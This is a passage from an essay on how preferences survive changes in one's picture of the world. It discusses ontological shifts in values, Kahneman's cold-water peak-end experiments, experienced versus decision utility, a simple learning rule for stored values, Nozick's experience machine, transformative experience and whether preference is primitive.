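The collector knows what replaced her concept of jade, but Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory, has discussed people whose concepts seem to have no clear replacement in physics. He thinks that fully facing this problem would mean rebuilding our picture of the world from physics while translating our values into its terms. Hardly anyone knows how to do this. In practice, he says, people keep their old picture and values, and add a few rules for consulting the new physics in special circumstances. The collector could likewise talk and choose as if jade were one stone, and distinguish the two minerals only when she fills in an insurance form.

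This works until the special circumstances include something she values. Suppose someone cares about her friends' survival and has always thought of a person as a single continuous physical thing. A machine now offers to scan her friend, destroy him and print an exact copy elsewhere. On her old picture, this is a death followed by the creation of someone new. But a physicist may tell her that the particles in a body were never the lasting things she imagined, and then it is unclear what the machine interrupts.

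Readers suggested two approaches. In one, she would study what makes her apply the label "same person", describe that in the new terms, and keep valuing whatever the label applies to. This resembles the translation between models that de Blanc tried for his corridor. It fails if the old label made no sense, or if the old model didn't cover the new case. For instance, someone who believes that the mind is a simple soul has no established way to classify a friend whose personality changes after brain damage.

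She could instead ask why she valued continuity. One reader answered that he wants his dealings with people to matter to them later. If he plans lunch with someone, he wants that person to remember. The printed copy would remember, so it would meet his standard. Another person might find that she wanted the same body, and that the copy's memories didn't comfort her. This second method gives clearer answers, but the reader who suggested it also called it more dangerous, because someone using it might decide on reflection to give up something she had valued all her life.

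Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considers an agent that wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, a value that looks too simple to have such problems. Another participant in the discussion had argued that learning more about the machine gives the agent no reason to change this value. In this view, the agent may discover what the gear is for or what atoms it consists of, but the agent's description of the gear was already accurate.

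Ngo replies that the description can become unclear in several ways. As the gear wears down and a mechanic repairs it, the agent has to decide how much of it can be replaced before it is a different gear. If the agent learns about relativity, it finds that "turning" and "a minute" depend on the observer's frame of reference. It may also realise that it had identified the gear as the one that drives the piston, when a different gear does this. Ngo admits that these cases are contrived, but he thinks most human values concern things much more complicated than a gear, so their descriptions can become unclear in more ways.

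His opponent answers that discovering the mistake about the piston does not change the agent's values. Similarly, if you are about to send money to a friend and notice that you have the wrong account number, you correct the number but still want the money to go to your friend. This seems right when the agent knew all along that it wanted the gear that drives the piston. It does not cover another case Ngo raises, in which the agent made no mistake. The agent cared about this gear, which does drive the piston. When it considers replacing the gear, it finds that it would accept a copy as long as the piston keeps moving. Ngo describes this as a change from valuing a physical thing to valuing a function. His opponent thinks the agent has only learned what it already valued.

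The same disagreement can arise over the collector's bangles. If she prefers nephrite after reading Damour, she may have discovered an old preference or formed a new one. If the preference is old, her past purchases are good evidence of it, provided they included both minerals in similar colours. If it is new, they show only what she liked before she had to choose between the two minerals.

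## Cold water: preferences as summaries of experiences

To find out what she liked about jade, the collector might recall how much she enjoyed each piece she has owned. This helps only if she remembers those experiences accurately. Some psychologists used a tub of cold water to test how accurately people remember experiences.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then left it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. Each expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long one.

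The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of it. During both trials the students reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. As the water warmed, discomfort fell by at least two points for 21 of them, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of those 21 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only five of them chose it.

This fits the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. For the 21 students, the worst and last moments of the short trial were both about 8.5. In the long trial they were 8.5 and 4.4, which average 6.45, so it seemed milder. But the long trial had more total discomfort. If discomfort fell steadily from 8.5 to 4.4 during the extra 30 seconds, those seconds added 30 × 6.45, or about 194 points, to the total.

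On average the students correctly judged the long trial to be longer, but this hardly affected their choices. One of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues agree that choosing the long trial was a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the slowly warming water.

The students seem to have averaged the discomfort over each trial when they should have added it up. Averaging is right for the forager because the mushroom on her plate belongs to one species or the other. But someone who chooses the long trial goes through every moment of its 90 seconds.

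### Later evidence

Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without asking for reports during the trials, and 24 of 37 people chose to repeat the long trial. Across both experiments, two thirds chose the long trial. In a later experiment, people showed the same preference with unpleasant noise, choosing ten seconds of a loud sound followed by four seconds of a quieter one over the ten loud seconds alone.

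*All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, a meta-analysis of 174 results, found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's later evaluations. The length of an experience had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did, so the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they rely on the peak and end in particular. The meta-analysis also covers how people rate past experiences, not which ones they choose to repeat.

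A trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), came closer to a real choice. For a randomly chosen half, doctors extended the procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another over the following years, with an odds ratio of 1.41. About half of all the patients returned, so this corresponds to roughly 55 per cent of those who had the extended procedure and 46 per cent of the others.

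The peak-end rule does not always hold. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The researchers expected people to be less satisfied with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone, as an earlier study had found, but they did not observe this effect. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews other limits. The influence of the peak and the end weakens after about three to seven weeks, when people rely more on general knowledge of what such events are like. The best predictor of how people evaluate a whole day is the average of its moments, weighted by how long each lasted.

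### Experienced and decision utility

So far, an outcome's utility has meant how much an agent wants it. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call this decision utility and infer it from choices. They contrast it with experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome is to live through. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in this second sense in the eighteenth century.

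Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories can make a milder version of his mistake, because they choose by remembered utility, their evaluation of an episode after it is over. To say when this is a mistake, Kahneman and colleagues define an episode's total utility, using three axioms:

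- Adding a stretch of neutral experience, neither good nor bad, changes nothing.
- Making any moment better never makes the whole worse.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better.

They prove that anyone who accepts all three must give each moment a value and rank episodes by the sum of those values over time. The first two are enough to criticise the students. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial leaves its total utility unchanged. Making those seconds painful cannot raise the total, so the long trial cannot be the better one.

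*Back to Kahneman*, a later article on this theory, points out that such a sum makes sense only if the measurements capture everything relevant about each moment and the episode is independent of others with which it might be combined. It argues that few episodes may meet both conditions. For instance, a patient who has had a colonoscopy may dread the next one for months. If an extra minute of mild discomfort spares the patient much of that dread, the longer procedure may have the higher total utility once we count the following year. Kahneman and colleagues can accept this, since they allow an outcome to include later episodes, so that the outcome of a safari can include the evenings spent showing slides of it. But the students picked the trial they disliked less in retrospect, and gave no sign of accepting more pain for the sake of a better memory.

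### A stored value and how it changes

The experiment suggests that type-level preferences are summaries of experiences. The forager's 10 for brown mushrooms, for example, may be a stored summary of the mushrooms she has eaten. She needs a summary because, as *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* notes, adding up the pleasure of every moment is not normally feasible. On this view, the summary is only a convenience, and she should replace it with the experiences it came from once she has a finer model of the world.

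The simplest rule for keeping such a summary moves the stored value V a fixed fraction a of the way towards each new experience x:

new V = V + a × (x − V)

If the stored value is 10 and the fraction is 0.1, eating a harmful mushroom, worth −8, lowers the value to 10 + 0.1 × (−18) = 8.2. Eating a good one, worth 12, raises it to 10.2. In a wood where nine mushrooms in ten are good, these changes balance on average, because 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8, so the stored value stays near 10. The forager doesn't need to know that there are two species or remember any particular meal.

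The drawback appears when the mix changes to half and half. The average mushroom is then worth 2, but most of her stored value comes from meals she ate before the change. If she goes on eating mushrooms, her stored value after n of them will be, on average,

2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

| Mushrooms eaten since the change | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stored value | 10 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

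The average falls below the value of bread, 6, only after the seventh mushroom. Those seven meals were each worth 4 less than bread on average, a total loss of 28. If she had stored a value for each species instead, and a neighbour had told her about the new mix, she could have worked out that a mushroom was now worth 2 on average and eaten bread that evening.

A larger fraction shortens the delay but makes the summary less stable. With a fraction of 0.5, a single harmful mushroom lowers the value from 10 to 1. In the original wood, where mushrooms are worth 10 on average, she would give them up after one bad night. She might never discover her error, because the stored value changes only when she eats another. Even with a fraction of 0.1, three harmful mushrooms in a row would lower the value to 5.1, and she would stop eating them.

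Unlike the fault in the cold-water experiment, the delay can be corrected by repetition. If the mix stays at half and half and she keeps eating, her stored value eventually settles around the correct average. Repetition does not correct a summary that ignores duration, because each new episode is distorted in the same way. In the noise experiment, people made ten choices in a row, five of them between a longer and a shorter sound, and their preference for the longer sounds did not fade.

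### Going back to the sources

Since summaries lose information, it seems sensible to consult the individual experiences when they are available. People who see the discomfort of a long and a short trial described side by side almost always choose the short one, though they tend to rate the long one as milder when they judge each separately. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how intense it was on average. Multiplying the two answers gives a better estimate of total utility than one overall rating.

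Often, though, people no longer remember the experiences behind a preference. A forager who followed the learning rule kept one number and forgot the individual meals. If she now learns that there are two species, she can't divide her 10 between them without remembering which meals made her ill. Under the summary view, she should replace the old preference with those memories, which she may no longer have. She would need to start two new records, or reason from what she knows about being ill.

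The experiment also shows that choices follow the summary even when better information is available, so to predict what the students will do, we should look at their remembered utility. It is less clear which of a patient's preferences a doctor should respect, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that there is a simple answer. They suppose that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure. Yet patients who had been through both a shorter and a longer version would generally choose to repeat the longer one, and we usually think that someone who has tried both options knows more than someone who has only read about them.

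The students' preference for less pain should take priority over their choice of trial, because they knew how long each trial lasted and agreed that duration mattered, but didn't take it into account. The colonoscopy patients' health may have benefited from the distorted summary if it made them more willing to return for a repeat examination, which can detect disease early. Even so, the summary was not an accurate account of what they went through.

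### Types one level down

The summary view assumes that each experience already has a value. If asked why the meal was worth −8, the forager would probably say that it made her feel sick, and feeling sick is a kind of experience. If the meal gets its value from belonging to a kind she dislikes, the view has only moved type-level preferences from kinds of food to kinds of feeling. Dividing the evening into individual cramps doesn't remove type-level preferences either, because she will still dislike each cramp for being a cramp.

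A defender of the view can reply that pain is a response rather than a judgement. The forager's −8 is the hurting itself, not a value she looks up after classifying the sensation as a cramp. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure and pain as "go" and "stop" signals that control behaviour in the present situation. These signals also vary with current needs. Salt tastes better to someone whose body is short of sodium, and food becomes less appealing over the course of a meal. So the value does not belong to "salty taste" as a type, because the body produces it afresh on each occasion.

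On this account, a single experience can have a value without any general preference behind it. The body responds in regular ways, but that doesn't amount to a preference, since a thermometer also responds regularly and has none. To average 12 and −8, however, the forager has to treat the flavour of one meal and the nausea of another as amounts of the same thing. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and distress to heat and cold, which they describe as effectively two scales that share a neutral point. The experiences themselves don't determine how much flavour makes up for how much nausea. The forager needs a view about how the two kinds of experience compare, which is a type-level preference of the sort the summary view was meant to replace.

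### Wanting what one will never experience

Some preferences don't seem to be about experiences. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would decline to plug in for life, because we want to do these things, not just feel as if we were doing them.

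If an outcome were only as valuable as the experiences it contains, people would have no reason to refuse the machine. However, someone might refuse because she doubts that it will work or dislikes giving up the life she is used to. Another case avoids some of these complications. A participant in an online debate imagined having to choose between two futures for his sister. In one, she lives happily on Mars, but he can never contact her again. In the other, she dies, and a program without feelings impersonates her in cheerful weekly chats. Either way, he will forget having made the choice. He said he would choose Mars without hesitation, though the chats would give him more pleasant experiences.

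His opponent answered that people can only evaluate their own reactions. On this account, he chooses Mars because the thought of letting his sister die is painful now, and that pain outweighs years of missing her. But the thought would not hurt so much if he did not already care whether she lived. His brain may well arrive at the choice through this reaction, but he is choosing a future for his sister.

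The summary view can still be right about where such preferences come from. He probably cares about his sister because of the years they spent together. But a preference can come from experiences without being about them. If he replaced his concern for her with the experiences that produced it, he would have a record of how he felt in her company, which would not explain why it matters that she is alive on a planet he will never visit.

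### Choosing before the experience

People must also make choices about things they have never experienced, such as having a first child. In her book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes their core preferences or how they experience being themselves.

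Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, reconstructs Paul's argument about the first kind. A preference is rational only if it rests on information about the outcomes. People usually get that information by imagining what each outcome would be like, but no one can fully imagine a new kind of experience. A woman deciding whether to have a child could rely on statistics or on what other parents tell her, but Paul thinks the resulting preference would not be authentically her own, so she cannot choose both rationally and authentically.

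Friedman replies that this result comes from Paul's additional requirements, not from decision theory, under which people should act on the beliefs and preferences they have, however they acquired them. Friedman also doubts that exact knowledge of a feeling is always necessary. A person can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark without ever having been mauled by one. Similarly, a customer choosing between two new ice-cream flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander has no basis for a preference until she learns that one is mint chocolate chip and the other is Oreo. She can then have an informed preference before tasting either.

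In both of Friedman's cases, someone values an unfamiliar thing by the familiar kind it belongs to. The shark attack gets its value from extreme pain, and Abracadabra from mint chocolate chip. This is close to the inheritance rule, which works well here. The summary view needs something similar, because the learning rule cannot start without an initial value. Before her first brown mushroom, the forager had no experiences to summarise, so she must have guessed from what she thought of similar food. With a fraction of 0.1, that guess still carries 35 per cent of the weight in her stored value after ten meals.

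Having a child is a harder case because familiar kinds of experience cover less of it. As Friedman says, a prospective parent can know a great deal about the costs, the moral considerations and even some of the feelings. But if parenthood is also personally transformative, it may change the standard by which she judges it. If it does, her later evaluation will be well informed but will reflect preferences she did not have when she chose, so she cannot treat it simply as a more accurate version of her earlier one.

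### Whether preferring is a state of its own

The summary view assumes that the forager has one number for mushrooms and another for bread, and that preferring mushrooms consists in the first number being higher. In *Is preference primitive*, Mulligan calls such a preference an internal relation between attitudes. If Sam is very pleased about one thing and slightly pleased about another, that seems enough for him to prefer the first. He doesn't need any further mental state, or any impression that one is better.

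This account suits attitudes that differ only in degree. Mulligan points out that it is less convincing if emotions also differ in kind. If someone admires one friend enormously and adores another a little, these two facts don't obviously settle which friend she prefers.

The alternative is that preferring is a mental act of its own, an impression that one thing is better than another. Mulligan argues that this need not be a judgement. For example, Giorgio glances at two new handbags and goes for one, perhaps without having formed an opinion of either by itself. Such an act may be the start of a lasting preference, much as a judgement is the start of a belief.

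Preferences of this second kind are primitive in that they don't consist of other attitudes. Demski's preferences over events were primitive in a different sense, because the agent did not derive them from preferences about finer states. An impression that one thing is better than another could concern kinds of things or particular things. Mulligan also thinks that people can prefer one object itself to another, such as Sweden to France. The philosopher G. H. von Wright suspected that this is really a preference between states of affairs, such as living in Sweden and living in France. But someone who is asked why she would rather live in Sweden can sensibly answer that she prefers Sweden to France. Mulligan concludes that these are different preferences, because one explains the other. If he is right, a preference for a country need not be a summary of visits to it, even if the visits caused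 it.

The cold-water research gives some support to the idea that comparing two experiences involves more than recalling a stored value for each. If preference were only a relation between separate evaluations, the trial that seems milder when people judge the descriptions one at a time should also be preferred when they see both together, but it almost never is. However, seeing both descriptions may have changed the evaluations by making people notice the extra half minute. Mulligan sees no reason why there should not be both preferences based on separate evaluations and preferences formed by direct comparison. The students who chose from memory may have had the first kind, and the people who compared the descriptions the second.
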